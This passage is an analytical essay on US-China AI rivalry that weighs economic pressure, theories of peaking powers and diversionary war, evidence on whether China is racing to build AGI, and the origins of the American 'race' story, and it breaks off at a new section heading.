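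Dependence on private investors could slow American AI much faster than local protests could. Ferguson reports a calculation that investors who put in $9 trillion would need a 10% return, or $900 billion of profit a year, which would take about $2.7 trillion of annual revenue. At the same return and profit margin, $4 trillion of investment would still require $1.2 trillion of revenue a year. If customers don't spend that much, investors may stop paying for new data centres, and a large fall in technology shares could cause a recession. A war over Taiwan would cut off the chips that much of this money is meant to buy, so a president deciding whether to fight would have to take a market crash into account.

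### Acting before the chance passes

Brands and Beckley think that trouble at home makes China more dangerous. A rising power can wait, they argue, because it will be stronger later. A power that grows quickly and then stalls still has the strength to act but expects to lose it. Beckley calls such a state a "peaking power" and distinguishes it from a declining power, which often has to reduce its commitments abroad to stay solvent.

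Brands and Beckley's two main examples are Germany in 1914 and Japan. Russia was adding 470,000 men to its armed forces, and Germany was set to be hopelessly outmatched by 1916 or 1917. Japan's growth fell from 6.1% a year in 1904–1919 to 1.8% in the 1920s, and it turned to conquest in the 1930s. It attacked in 1941 because an American oil embargo threatened to halt its expansion and it still had a temporary military advantage in the Pacific.

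Beckley's *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023) examines every fast-growing great power of the past 150 years that went through a long slowdown. He reports in *The Dangers of Peak China* (2023) that none became milder and most suppressed dissent at home while expanding abroad. But he uses "expansion" broadly enough to include Japan in the 1970s, which tried to secure its position through trade, investment and diplomacy as its post-war boom was ending. Brands and Beckley's list also includes the United States in the 1890s and France after the 1970s, neither of which attacked another great power. Beckley considers China a riskier case than 1970s Japan because it is a dictatorship and faces rising trade barriers. His evidence gives good reason to expect an assertive China, but weaker reason to expect war.

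Expecting to grow weaker isn't enough to make war worthwhile. Suppose a state wants something worth 100 and would lose 60 by fighting, whether or not it won. It has a 50% chance of winning today and a 30% chance in ten years, so war is worth −10 now and −30 later. If peace is worth 0 and will stay at 0, the state should not fight at all, even though its odds are better today. It has a reason to attack now only if it expects peace to become worse than −10, perhaps because it would lose something it already has.

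Chinese leaders might reason this way if they thought Taiwan was slipping away for good, or that a lack of chips would leave China permanently behind. Ferguson thinks Beijing's most obvious move would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait and TSMC. He adds that it might not need to invade, because it could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenge the United States to resist. This would be less risky than an invasion, though TSMC's factories would still need foreign supplies and willing engineers. The chip shortage that slows Chinese AI could therefore also tempt Beijing to take a risk.

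Hass objects that a peaking power will behave as Brands and Beckley expect only if its leaders believe it has peaked. He finds no public evidence that China's leaders believe this. In March 2024 Xi told American executives that China would not peak, and the Chinese officials and experts Hass spoke to in private mostly thought the United States was in relative decline. They saw progress in shipbuilding, electric vehicles and China's influence in developing countries. Leaders rarely announce that their country is in decline, so the private conversations are better evidence than Xi's speeches. Hass's reply also weakens the optimist's argument, because leaders who play down their economic problems are less likely to be held back by them.

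### Starting a conflict as a distraction

Leaders in trouble may also start a conflict because they expect the public to rally behind them. Political scientists call this diversionary war, and the evidence for it is mixed. A review, *The Rally Round the Flag Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force*, concludes that leaders have few incentives to start conflicts to gain popularity. In *The Limits of Diversion* (2010), M. Taylor Fravel examined Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus, which the theory should have explained easily, and found little support for it. Some leaders may still try diversionary war. Reviewing Amy Oakes's book on it, Matthew Butler reports that in her historical cases it increased unrest in the long run, yet leaders kept choosing it.

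China has often done the opposite. In *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005), Fravel found that China had offered substantial compromises in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, usually receiving less than half of the contested land.

| Type of dispute | Number of disputes | Disputes in which China offered a compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Land borders | 16 | 16 |
| Offshore islands | 4 | 1 |
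| Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao | 3 | 0 |

China made many of its offers to compromise over disputed land when the Communist Party felt insecure at home, including after the revolt in Tibet, the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Neighbouring governments could help by closing their borders to rebels or refusing them shelter, so China had reason to trade land for their cooperation. In its settlement with Nepal in the early 1960s, China received only 6% of the disputed land.

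In the same study, however, Fravel argued that China's leaders regard recovering Taiwan as part of their claim to rule, and that few threats at home or abroad would be great enough to make them compromise. According to Shorenstein APARC's *A World Safe for Autocracy*, Jessica Chen Weiss has similarly concluded from her own research that the more an issue matters to the Party's legitimacy, the harder concessions become and the more likely foreign pressure is to backfire.

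In *The Myth of Chinese Diversionary War* (2023), Fravel concluded that Chinese leaders have rarely, if ever, started a conflict purely as a diversion. But weakness at home makes them react more strongly to challenges from abroad. In 1962, while China was suffering from famine and the aftermath of the Tibetan revolt, India increased its forces along the disputed border. China attacked, and in Fravel's view Mao wanted to destroy the new Indian positions and correct any impression that China was weak. China also reacted harshly in 2012, when Japan bought three of the disputed Senkaku Islands shortly before a tense change of Party leadership. An American president who increased pressure on China during a Chinese slump, expecting it to give way, could therefore provoke the confrontation he wanted to avoid.

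The best evidence of diversion by China comes from Brookings' *Diversionary aggression in Chinese foreign policy*, which uses records of more than 3,000 interactions between China and the United States from 1990 to 2010. When the Shanghai stock market fell by 5–15%, China became twice as likely to start a dispute with the United States. The proposed explanation is that elites held many of the shares, so their losses made them more dangerous to the leader, who tried to protect himself by becoming more popular.

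These disputes were mostly for show. China quadrupled its diplomacy with the United States in the month after each episode, almost always in private. In 2010, after the market fell by a third and then stabilised, Chinese officials resumed military exchanges and softened their statements about the South China Sea. The data end before Xi took power, but Fravel notes that China started no violent crisis when the market lost almost 45% in 2015–16. Falling markets may therefore make Chinese leaders more quarrelsome without making them more willing to fight.

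Chinese leaders also have little reason to expect that discontent at home will build public support for a conflict abroad. Alkon and Logan (2025), in *Domestic Kindling, International Sparks?*, used a survey experiment to test whether discontent over the coronavirus and the economic slowdown affected what Chinese people wanted from foreign policy, and found no such link. A suitable enemy would also be hard to find. A study summarised in Peace Science Digest found that diversionary conflicts during unrest more often target stronger states, presumably because beating a weak one wins a leader little credit. For China that would mean the United States, and a leader who lost such a war might also lose power.

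### Limits that AI could loosen

Even if both governments were preoccupied at home, their companies could keep racing and make each government less sure of its safety. American companies don't need an order from the president to build more powerful models. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs many firewalls, and a series of flaws in Linux that could give an attacker total control of a machine. Ferguson thinks Beijing could reasonably see this as a threat. A private company had given Chinese leaders something new to fear while the American government was still arguing about regulation.

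AI could also ease China's shortage of workers, though probably not soon. An ageing China will need carers and factory workers, and automating their work takes robots as well as software. In research that Ferguson cites, Erik Brynjolfsson found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6% in the three years after ChatGPT appeared, or by 16% after allowing for other influences. Software developers and customer-service agents were among those affected. China already has high youth unemployment, so AI could add to discontent among graduates well before it relieves the shortage.

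Leaders might find war easier to justify to their people if machines replaced soldiers, but Ferguson sees little sign of this in Ukraine, where AI has made drones more lethal and death rates at the front are exceptionally high. He suggests that commanders who rely on AI may even become more willing to sacrifice their own troops. AI can also lead armed forces to use up other resources faster. In the 2026 war against Iran, it helped American forces strike more than 2,000 targets in four days, but they ran down stocks of some weapons, which will take many months to replace.

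AI has probably helped most with policing. When protests against China's Covid restrictions spread in November 2022, police used mobile-phone location data to find the participants, and the protests lasted only a few days. Better AI could let fewer officers do more of this work. A Party that worried less about unrest could impose more hardship on its people in a long war. But it would also have less reason to fear that foreigners were exploiting its weakness, and that fear made it react so strongly in 1962 and 2012.

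### Cautious about war but still rivals

Trade and debt give both governments good reasons not to start a war deliberately. These reasons are weakest over Taiwan, where the Chinese Communist Party may think that backing down would harm it more than a recession would. They also do little to reduce the rivalry over AI, because a government can subsidise chips, restrict exports and support its companies without risking a war.

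Problems at home can make the rivalry worse. China steers savings into factories that make more than its own consumers buy, then tries to sell the surplus abroad. Hass reports growing resistance to these exports in the United States, the European Union, Indonesia and Brazil. In the United States, opponents of AI regulation cite China as a reason not to regulate. Leading the Future, a political group that has raised more than $125 million, warns that rules would help China gain "global AI superiority". In the Brookings discussion, Edelman said that American talk of a race struck him as a way to justify policy after the fact, as the domestic politics of AI became more complicated. If he is right, stronger opposition to AI at home gives politicians more reason to talk about China.

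Kulacki warns that economic competition of this kind will not stay peaceful. He thinks post-war trade rules have kept it within limits, and that governments are increasing the risk of war by disregarding those rules. But he doesn't explain how a dispute over exports would turn into fighting, and economic problems at home give both governments a reason to settle such disputes, as they did temporarily with their October 2025 trade truce.

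## Whether China is racing to build AGI

Americans who want to build AI quickly often argue that China is racing to build AGI and will build it first if the United States slows down. If China is not racing, part of the rivalry comes from misperception, even if the two governments' aims conflict elsewhere.

Two countries can work hard on AI without racing to AGI. A race to AGI requires four things:

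1. **A shared goal.** Both sides are trying to build AGI, which is more specific than wanting better or more widely used AI.
2. **A prize for arriving first.** Each side expects to be much worse off if it comes second.
3. **Awareness of the rival.** Each side follows the other's progress.
4. **Effort that rises with the rival's effort.** Each side speeds up when it thinks the other has done so.

One side can believe it is in a race when it isn't. Scientists on the Manhattan Project hurried because they feared a German atomic bomb, although Germany had decided in 1942 against a full-scale bomb programme. A country's government and its companies can also want different things, so the table lists them separately.

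| Condition | US government | Leading US companies | Chinese government | Leading Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is the goal | Partly: it wants dominance in AI of every kind | Yes, for several | Weakly: it wants to explore AGI, with no deadline | Yes, for some |
| Prize for being first | Yes | Yes | Yes for AI in general, unclear for AGI | Yes, mainly a commercial one |
| Awareness of the rival | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
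| Effort rises with the rival's | Yes | Yes, but mostly with that of other US companies | Yes for chips, with no visible sprint to AGI | Yes, within limits set by chips and money |

American companies come closest to meeting all four conditions. Johanna Costigan notes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on Chinese technology policy, that OpenAI's Sam Altman called AGI "a near-term thing" in February 2026. A month earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had predicted something equivalent within one to two years. These companies' closest competitors are also American, so much of their effort would probably continue even if China stopped. It is harder to determine whether anyone in China is also racing to build AGI.

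### What the Chinese government has planned

When the State Council, China's cabinet, published its 2017 AI plan, it wanted China to lead the world in the technology. The first paragraph of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) refers to building China's "first-mover advantage", and the plan's goal for 2030 was to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation. Its numerical targets were for industry size. The core AI industry was to be worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030.

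The State Council's plan covers robots, driverless vehicles, voice recognition, chips and much else. It comes nearest to AGI in its section on basic research, where one aim is to combine people and machines in systems whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". This ambitious goal is one item in a long list, and the State Council gave it no deadline of its own.

In August 2025 the State Council turned to AI adoption with its AI Plus policy. *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for the use of AI agents and new smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to become an "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035. None of these targets mentions AGI, and China could reach the first two with models no more capable than today's. The State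 Council also supports research on several technical paths, so it is not relying solely on the American companies' main method of training ever larger models on ever more compute.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026, mentions AGI. In Sinocism's bilingual edition, *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, one sentence encourages work on AI agents, robots and other technologies, and ends with a call to explore development paths for general AI. It gives no date, budget or responsible agency. A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, notes that this is less than half a sentence in a 140-page document and concludes that the drafters probably don't understand what AGI would mean, though they may instead understand it and doubt that it is close.

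In *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, analysts at the consultancy Trivium China favour something like the second explanation. They read "explore" as a hedge by a government that may not be convinced that bigger models are the only route to more general AI, or may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. Costigan adds that the Government Work Report, which came out at the same time and sets out the year's tasks, left AGI out. She infers that Beijing regards AGI as a longer-term matter.

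AI as a whole has become far more important to Beijing. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan. He also finds striking similarities to the American AI Action Plan, since both governments want to accelerate AI and treat it as crucial to strategic competition. The Chinese drafters use military language, including a call to "storm heavily fortified positions". But when they write about seizing the commanding heights of AI, they mean its use in industry. *China's Next Technology Push*, from the German Marshall Fund, likewise finds that Beijing is prioritizing broad deployment over an exclusive focus on the frontier.

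### A Chinese term with two meanings

Chinese officials call AGI *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). *Tongyong* means general, or all-purpose, as opposed to *zhuanyong*, or special-purpose. A system that only recognises faces is special-purpose, while a chatbot that translates, writes code and answers medical questions is all-purpose, even if it does none of these as well as a skilled person. A Chinese official who calls for more *tongyong* AI can therefore mean something close to an ordinary chatbot, whereas American definitions of AGI usually compare the system with human intelligence.

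Translators have disagreed about how to render *tongyong* AI. The 2017 plan lists data-driven *tongyong* AI among its research topics. DigiChina's translators wrote "common AI", which few readers would connect with AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published in autumn 2025, translates the same phrase as "general artificial intelligence" and presents it as the start of a state policy on AGI. If that reading is right, Trivium's analysts are wrong to describe the 2026 plan as the first major national policy document to refer explicitly to AGI.

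In early 2025, the newsletter ChinaTalk explored the ambiguity through a staged debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. The Believer points out that the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, stressed the development of *tongyong* AI in spring 2023, when everyone in the field was talking about AGI. The Skeptic answers that Party media usually clarify such announcements afterwards. Within a couple of months, a *People's Daily* article explained the term by contrasting specialised AI with AI that can do many tasks, which it described as still in its early stages.

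The Believer cites a later article in the same newspaper, published in February 2025 by Gao Wen, who runs a major state laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI. Gao wrote that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI, and that AI was a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". "Strong AI" is much closer to the American idea of AGI. However, Gao is an adviser, and his article doesn't show that Xi agreed with him.

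The projects that officials fund as *tongyong* AI are better evidence of their aims than the term itself. After the Politburo meeting, the industry ministry made *tongyong* AI a priority in a funding round, alongside humanoid robots and the metaverse. According to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, the target was data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, about 1% of the 100,000 chips in the largest American clusters at the time. Anhui province co-hosted a national competition for more than 300 teams and offered subsidies to winners who moved there. These efforts look much more like ordinary industrial policy than an attempt to build a machine that outperforms people.

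One state-backed body, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), does pursue AGI in something like the American sense. It opened in 2020 with support from two ministries, the city government and two leading universities, and it aims to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. The city's 2023 AGI measures also promote brain-inspired AI and systems with physical bodies. Beijing is therefore funding AGI research, but governments fund a lot of research that they don't expect to produce results for decades.

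### The case for a state goal

The Jamestown article makes the fullest argument that Beijing already treats AGI as a national goal. It mainly claims that frontier research and broad adoption support each other. Adoption brings in money and wins public support for the Party, while breakthroughs make China less dependent on foreign technology. If so, China's many policies promoting AI in factories and hospitals aren't evidence against an interest in AGI, and people who call its approach purely practical are wrong to treat adoption and AGI as alternatives.

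This is a good objection to the common argument that AI Plus shows China isn't pursuing AGI. American companies also sell chatbots to offices while they work towards AGI. But the fact that AI Plus is compatible with an AGI goal doesn't show that Beijing has one, and the article relies on broad readings of its evidence to argue that it does.

In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo to seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage. The article treats this remark as a tacit endorsement of AGI, although he was talking about AI in general. It also says that a 2018 speech by Xi presupposed AGI ambitions, but acknowledges that he did not use the term. Its evidence includes a June 2025 industry ministry meeting that discussed "general large models", the models behind ordinary chatbots. Mentions of large models or AI agents are weak evidence of an AGI programme, because almost any government with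 an AI policy makes them.

Xi's words and the 2017 plan show that Beijing wants to be among the first in AI and fears falling behind. Racing to build AGI would make sense if Beijing also believed that AGI is near and that the first country to get it will dominate the others, but evidence for those beliefs is missing. ChinaTalk found no clear sign that senior policymakers expected AGI soon.

### Companies that do want AGI

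Several Chinese company leaders have stated the goal as plainly as any American:

- **DeepSeek:** Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, says, "Our destination is AGI."
- **Alibaba:** Eddie Wu, the chief executive, called AGI the company's ultimate goal in early 2025. By September he was calling AGI a certainty and had moved the ultimate goal to superintelligence.
- **Zhipu, also known as Z.ai:** Its founder, Tang Jie, says that the company is planning for AGI, does research related to superintelligence and aims to lead the world.
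- **Moonshot AI:** Its chief executive, Yang Zhilin, called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years".

Wu used the English letters "AGI" in his September speech and has defined AGI as AI with more than 80% of human capabilities, so the ambiguity of the Chinese term is not a problem here.

Company leaders everywhere have reasons to talk up AGI, since grand aims attract money and talented staff. Liang's statements are harder to dismiss because in early 2025 DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, was paying for all its work, and he had no outside investors to impress. Not all his competitors share his view. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, said the most powerful AI was still far from AGI and nobody knew how to get there. Another company, 01.AI, backed away from building its own large models.

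These companies describe mostly commercial rewards for building AGI. Wu reasons that wages make up half of the world's economic output, so a system that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. A company can want to be first for that reason without wanting to help its government dominate another country. Alvin Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (Asia Society, spring 2026) adds that Chinese AI companies spend far more effort competing with one another than coordinating against the United States. Z.ai earns most of its revenue by installing its models on business customers' own computers, while MiniMax earns about 70% of its revenue from customers abroad who pay to use its models online.

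American fears are also about what Beijing might do later. If DeepSeek came close to AGI, the Chinese government could take control of the work even if it had never ordered it, and Graylin accepts that the state can direct companies when it sees critical national interests at stake. Chinese officials could say the same about Washington and OpenAI. A lack of state direction today therefore shows that the Chinese government isn't racing to build AGI now, but offers little assurance about what would happen if AGI were close.

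### Investment in both countries

American companies spend far more than Chinese ones, though the published figures cover different things.

| Investor | Period | Amount | Yearly average | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Three years from early 2025 | $52.4 billion | $17.5 billion | Cloud and AI hardware |
| Bank of China | Five years from January 2025 | $140 billion | $28 billion | Loans, shares, bonds and insurance for the whole AI industry, including robotics and new materials |
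| Amazon | 2024 | $77.8 billion | $77.8 billion | Capital spending |
| Microsoft | 2024 | $75.6 billion | $75.6 billion | Capital spending |
| Google | 2024 | $52.6 billion | $52.6 billion | Capital spending |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 2026, as announced early in the year | $650 billion | $650 billion | AI spending |

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, by the China specialist Kyle Chan, gives the 2026 total, and the other figures come from ChinaTalk. In 2024 Amazon, Microsoft and Google spent an average of $69 billion each, about four times what Alibaba planned to spend per year. The four companies' plans for 2026 average $162 billion each, or nine times Alibaba's planned annual spending. The ninefold ratio is too high if Alibaba has raised its budget since early 2025, and the American companies' 2024 spending included things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's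 warehouses. Adjusting for these differences is unlikely to close such a wide gap.

Chinese start-ups were in an even weaker position. In early 2025, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at $61.5 billion, while no major Chinese AI start-up with outside investors was worth more than $3.3 billion. Liang complained that Chinese investors wanted quick returns. Investors then became more optimistic. Allen Zhu, an investor who had called believers in AGI delusional, said that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in it. Zhipu and MiniMax have since gone public.

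Low spending can reflect either a lack of interest or a lack of money, so the trend in spending is more informative than the total. Alibaba planned to invest more over three years than it had over the previous decade. This sharp increase came just after DeepSeek's success. It meets the fourth condition if Alibaba was responding to American companies, but Alibaba was also competing with DeepSeek and other Chinese companies for cloud customers.

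### Whether Beijing has pooled its compute

Governments often concentrate scarce resources when they want to build something quickly. China built its first atomic bomb, hydrogen bomb and satellite this way, and Xi has praised that kind of mobilisation in general terms. As of early 2025, ChinaTalk saw no sign that he had applied this approach to AGI.

China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, according to estimates that ChinaTalk cites. A tenth of them would have been enough for a cluster of 100,000, the size American companies were then building, though a Chinese one would have been less powerful because most Chinese buyers couldn't get the best chips. But the chips were scattered across many small data centres, and a good number were idle. Local governments had built the centres to meet official targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them.

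Beijing is now trying to put the idle chips to use. In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China describes a national network that sends computing jobs to data centres with spare capacity. The new plan also restricts where local officials can build data centres and pushes organisations to rent computing from large cloud companies. By her figures, about 28% of Chinese computing takes place in the cloud, compared with roughly 60% in the United States.

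This kind of pooling is useful for running finished models for millions of customers. It is much less useful for training a frontier model, because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results during training, and long distances slow them down. For that, China would need very large clusters in one place. In the Five-Year Plan, the government promises only to consider whether to build them. The English text in the Sinocism edition sounds firmer because it uses the phrase "demonstration and construction", but the Chinese verb, *lunzheng*, means to examine the case for something.

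Beijing has also not placed frontier research under state direction. Charles Sun of Yale writes in the forum that the state is not telling companies to build particular models or adopt particular chips. Instead, it makes the choices it prefers cheaper. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and subsidies have reportedly halved the electricity costs of some data centres that use Chinese chips. The Five-Year Plan also gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach in state-funded projects, which a government that wanted a single national AGI project would more likely reduce.

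### Beijing's limits on Nvidia chips

Beijing's most revealing decision so far left Chinese AI companies with fewer chips. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, Beijing restricted imports to protect demand for Chinese chips. Companies needed official approval to buy the H200, and Graylin, citing the US commerce secretary, reported in spring 2026 that Nvidia had not sold a single one in China.

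By restricting purchases of H200 chips, Chinese leaders accepted slower AI progress now in return for more independence later. That makes sense if they think the contest will last for decades, or if they mainly fear that Washington will cut off the supply again. If they had expected AGI within two or three years and thought that the first country to build it would dominate the world, they would have bought every H200 they could get and worried about their own chipmakers later.

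The decision is therefore strong evidence against a sprint to AGI, but weaker evidence against AGI as a distant goal. It also shows how much the government and the companies can differ, since an engineer at a Chinese lab who wanted to reach AGI first would have seen the restrictions as a serious setback.

China's push to make its own chips would make sense without an AGI race, though people sometimes take it as proof of one. China needs chips for cars, phones, factories and weapons, and American export controls gave it an obvious reason to stop relying on imports. The latest round of the state's semiconductor fund was worth $47 billion, and the Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to end dependence on foreign technology. An article in *Study Times*, the journal of the Party's main training school, justified these measures by pointing to American and European subsidies for chipmakers.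 China is clearly increasing its effort in response to its rivals' efforts, and its goal is a secure supply of chips.

### Military AI

China's armed forces also want AI. According to Janes, a defence publisher, the Five-Year Plan prioritises what the military calls "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI, unmanned vehicles and information networks. The United States wants similar systems, each country watches the other, and either could lose a war by falling behind. The two countries may well meet all four conditions for a race in military AI.

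Most of these systems don't need AGI. Graylin argues that armed forces gain more from AI they have tested and built into their operations than from the newest model. He cites reports that American forces planned their 2026 operations against Iran with a 20-month-old version of Anthropic's Claude because newer models had not passed the military's approval process. If he is right, a country whose most advanced models are some months behind could still have the better military AI.

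Cyber operations are the main exception, since a stronger model can find flaws that a weaker one misses. Chinese generals could want frontier models for that reason alone. Graylin thinks such advantages are short-lived, because other companies soon match the leading model. But an advantage of a few months could matter a great deal if a crisis occurred during that time.

### Could China be hiding a race?

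Chinese leaders might want AGI as much as American companies do but lack the means or keep quiet about it. ChinaTalk's Believer claims that China would build giant clusters if it had the chips. This is probably true of companies. Chan also thinks that export controls and tighter budgets forced Chinese developers to focus on efficiency, so their modest clusters reveal little about their ambitions. The argument is much weaker for the government, which could have gathered the chips already in the country and let in more.

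A secret effort to build AGI is harder to rule out. Beijing could easily leave AGI out of a public document, and officials who wanted to avoid alarming Washington would do so. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's promise that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition" deserves little weight for the same reason. Evidence that is hard to fake is more useful.

If China had a secret AGI project, a very large cluster would be hard to hide, because it would use as much electricity as a small city and need cooling equipment that satellites can see. The project could rent space in existing data centres, but this would take compute from companies that are already short of it, and their staff would notice. A research team is easier to hide, though its members can give the project away if they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists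 had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly guessed that they were working on a bomb.

DeepSeek and other Chinese AI companies still release detailed technical reports along with their open-weight models, and American competitors can study both. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power would have a strong reason to stop this. But the openness could end. Companies adopted it largely because free models attract customers and researchers, Alibaba has debated whether to keep more of its work closed, and Chorzempa notes that nothing in the Five-Year Plan prevents companies from doing so.

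### Several races at once

If China isn't sprinting to AGI, it is still competing hard. Chan argues that its companies are running at least three other races:

- **Efficiency.** Developers try to get more from each chip, for example by storing a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs less memory.
- **Adoption.** Companies give models away to win users around the world. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, downloads of Chinese models have overtaken those of American ones.
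- **Physical AI.** Chinese companies are putting AI into cars, phones, delivery drones and humanoid robots, and can manufacture them cheaply in large numbers.

Graylin goes further and says it isn't a race if the competitors are headed to different destinations. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* similarly contrasts Beijing's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. These descriptions fit the two governments' plans better than they fit the technology. A method that halves the cost of training lets a company train a model that would otherwise have needed twice the budget. China's work on efficiency therefore brings AGI closer, whatever its purpose, and American companies can copy the methods Chinese companies publish.

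Adoption can also encourage frontier development. Customers provide revenue for the next model, and a country whose factories and hospitals run on AI has more reason to want better AI. China could thus move towards AGI through a series of commercial decisions without its government ever deciding to race. US officials might find this hard to distinguish from a deliberate plan.

Graylin compares the situation to a stag hunt in which the United States chases the stag, superintelligence, while China collects rabbits, practical uses of AI. The comparison doesn't really work, because the hunters need each other to catch the stag, while American companies may build superintelligence without China's help. Mutual restraint fits the role of the stag better, since neither country can achieve it alone. Because China is interested in practical uses, it would give up less by holding back at the frontier,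 which should make an agreement easier if Washington wants one.

### Signs that would show a change

Beijing's view of AGI may have changed since these sources were published. ChinaTalk's debate dates from early 2025, the Jamestown article from that autumn, and the commentary on the Five-Year Plan from March 2026. Since then, Chinese leaders have seen American models become much better at finding flaws in software, Moonshot AI has come close to the frontier in some tasks, and Xi and Trump have announced a dialogue on AI. Any of these could persuade a government that saw AI mainly as an industrial tool in the spring to take AGI more seriously by the end of the year.

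ChinaTalk suggested watching for two changes together: a radical concentration of resources by the state or large investors, and a new tone in public statements. The past behaviour of Chinese officials and companies suggests some more specific signs:

| Sign | Why it would matter |
|---|---|
| Beijing lets companies buy all the foreign AI chips they can get | It would be putting speed ahead of self-reliance |
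| The government builds one very large cluster and decides who uses it | It would be choosing a frontier project over many smaller users |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba and others stop publishing their best models and methods | The state may have come to see them as strategic secrets, though companies could also do this to earn more |
| The annual work report gives AGI a deadline and a responsible agency | Officials would have to show results within a year |

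More money for Chinese chip factories would by itself be weak evidence that China is racing to build AGI, because Beijing would want those factories even if nobody had proposed building AGI.

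## Where the story of an AI race came from and what it does

Many American officials believe that China is racing to build AGI, although Beijing's plans and spending give little sign of it. This belief is usually part of the race story, the public claim that the United States and China are in a race to AGI whose winner will gain lasting dominance. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2026), a book chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, the Cambridge AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", including companies, investors and policy bodies.

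*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which Ó hÉigeartaigh finds it plausible that AI will one day let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. But he considers it a fiction that China is already racing for that advantage.

### Who told the story, and what they wanted

In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors published a longer history, *When the Chips Are Down*. It traces the story since 2017 through advertisements, white papers, congressional testimony and lobbying campaigns, and compares what people said about China with the policies they wanted. It also tracks the money and careers that connect companies, foundations, research centres and the White House. One of the four drew on it for *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer.

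| Year | Who warned about China | What they asked for | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, in the Senate | Room to develop facial recognition | Fewer limits on Facebook's products |
| 2021 | A national commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment | Contracts for the industry that many of its members came from |
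| 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, in a widely read essay | A trillion-dollar build-out of computing and power | Returns for the investment fund he started soon afterwards |
| 2025 | Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, in a full-page newspaper advertisement | A five-point plan to win the "AI war" | More defence work, after a $249 million contract in 2022 |
| 2025 | OpenAI, in comments on the AI Action Plan | Faster building of data centres, more government use of AI and freer use of copyrighted works | Lower costs and a large customer |

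AGI became part of the race story late. In 2018 Zuckerberg was talking about ordinary commercial competition, and defence companies about weapons. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, senior Biden administration officials came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give the first country to have it a decisive strategic advantage. Their strategy of slowing China by restricting its access to chips followed from these beliefs, though the first broad controls came a month before ChatGPT.

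Companies had made the same winner-takes-all argument to investors without mentioning China. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch document in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025–26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". In late 2026, several companies were still within months of one another in capability.

This kind of history is good evidence of who used the story and when, but much weaker evidence of how much difference they made, because it collects cases in which someone used the story, and we can't learn from those what officials would have believed if no one had used it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. If she is right, the companies were exploiting a fear that already existed.

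The funding is also hard to interpret, because Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about global catastrophes, has supported both people who promoted the race story and people who attack it. It paid for work at CSET and RAND, which both seem to have shaped Biden's policy. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), whose editors expect the race to intensify, lists it among the donors, though RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. Now called Coefficient Giving, the foundation is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

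### Altman's warning in 2017

According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

The claim was almost certainly false. A Manhattan Project would have needed a large budget, a staff and a lot of compute, and nobody has found such a project since. China published its national AI plan that year, but the plan's numerical targets were for the size of the AI industry.

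What Altman believed is less clear. He may have repeated rumours or read far too much into the plan. The account also depends on what an official remembered and told a magazine years later. The pitch didn't work, and OpenAI got its funding from Microsoft, which has invested $13 billion in the company.

### The commission's Manhattan Project

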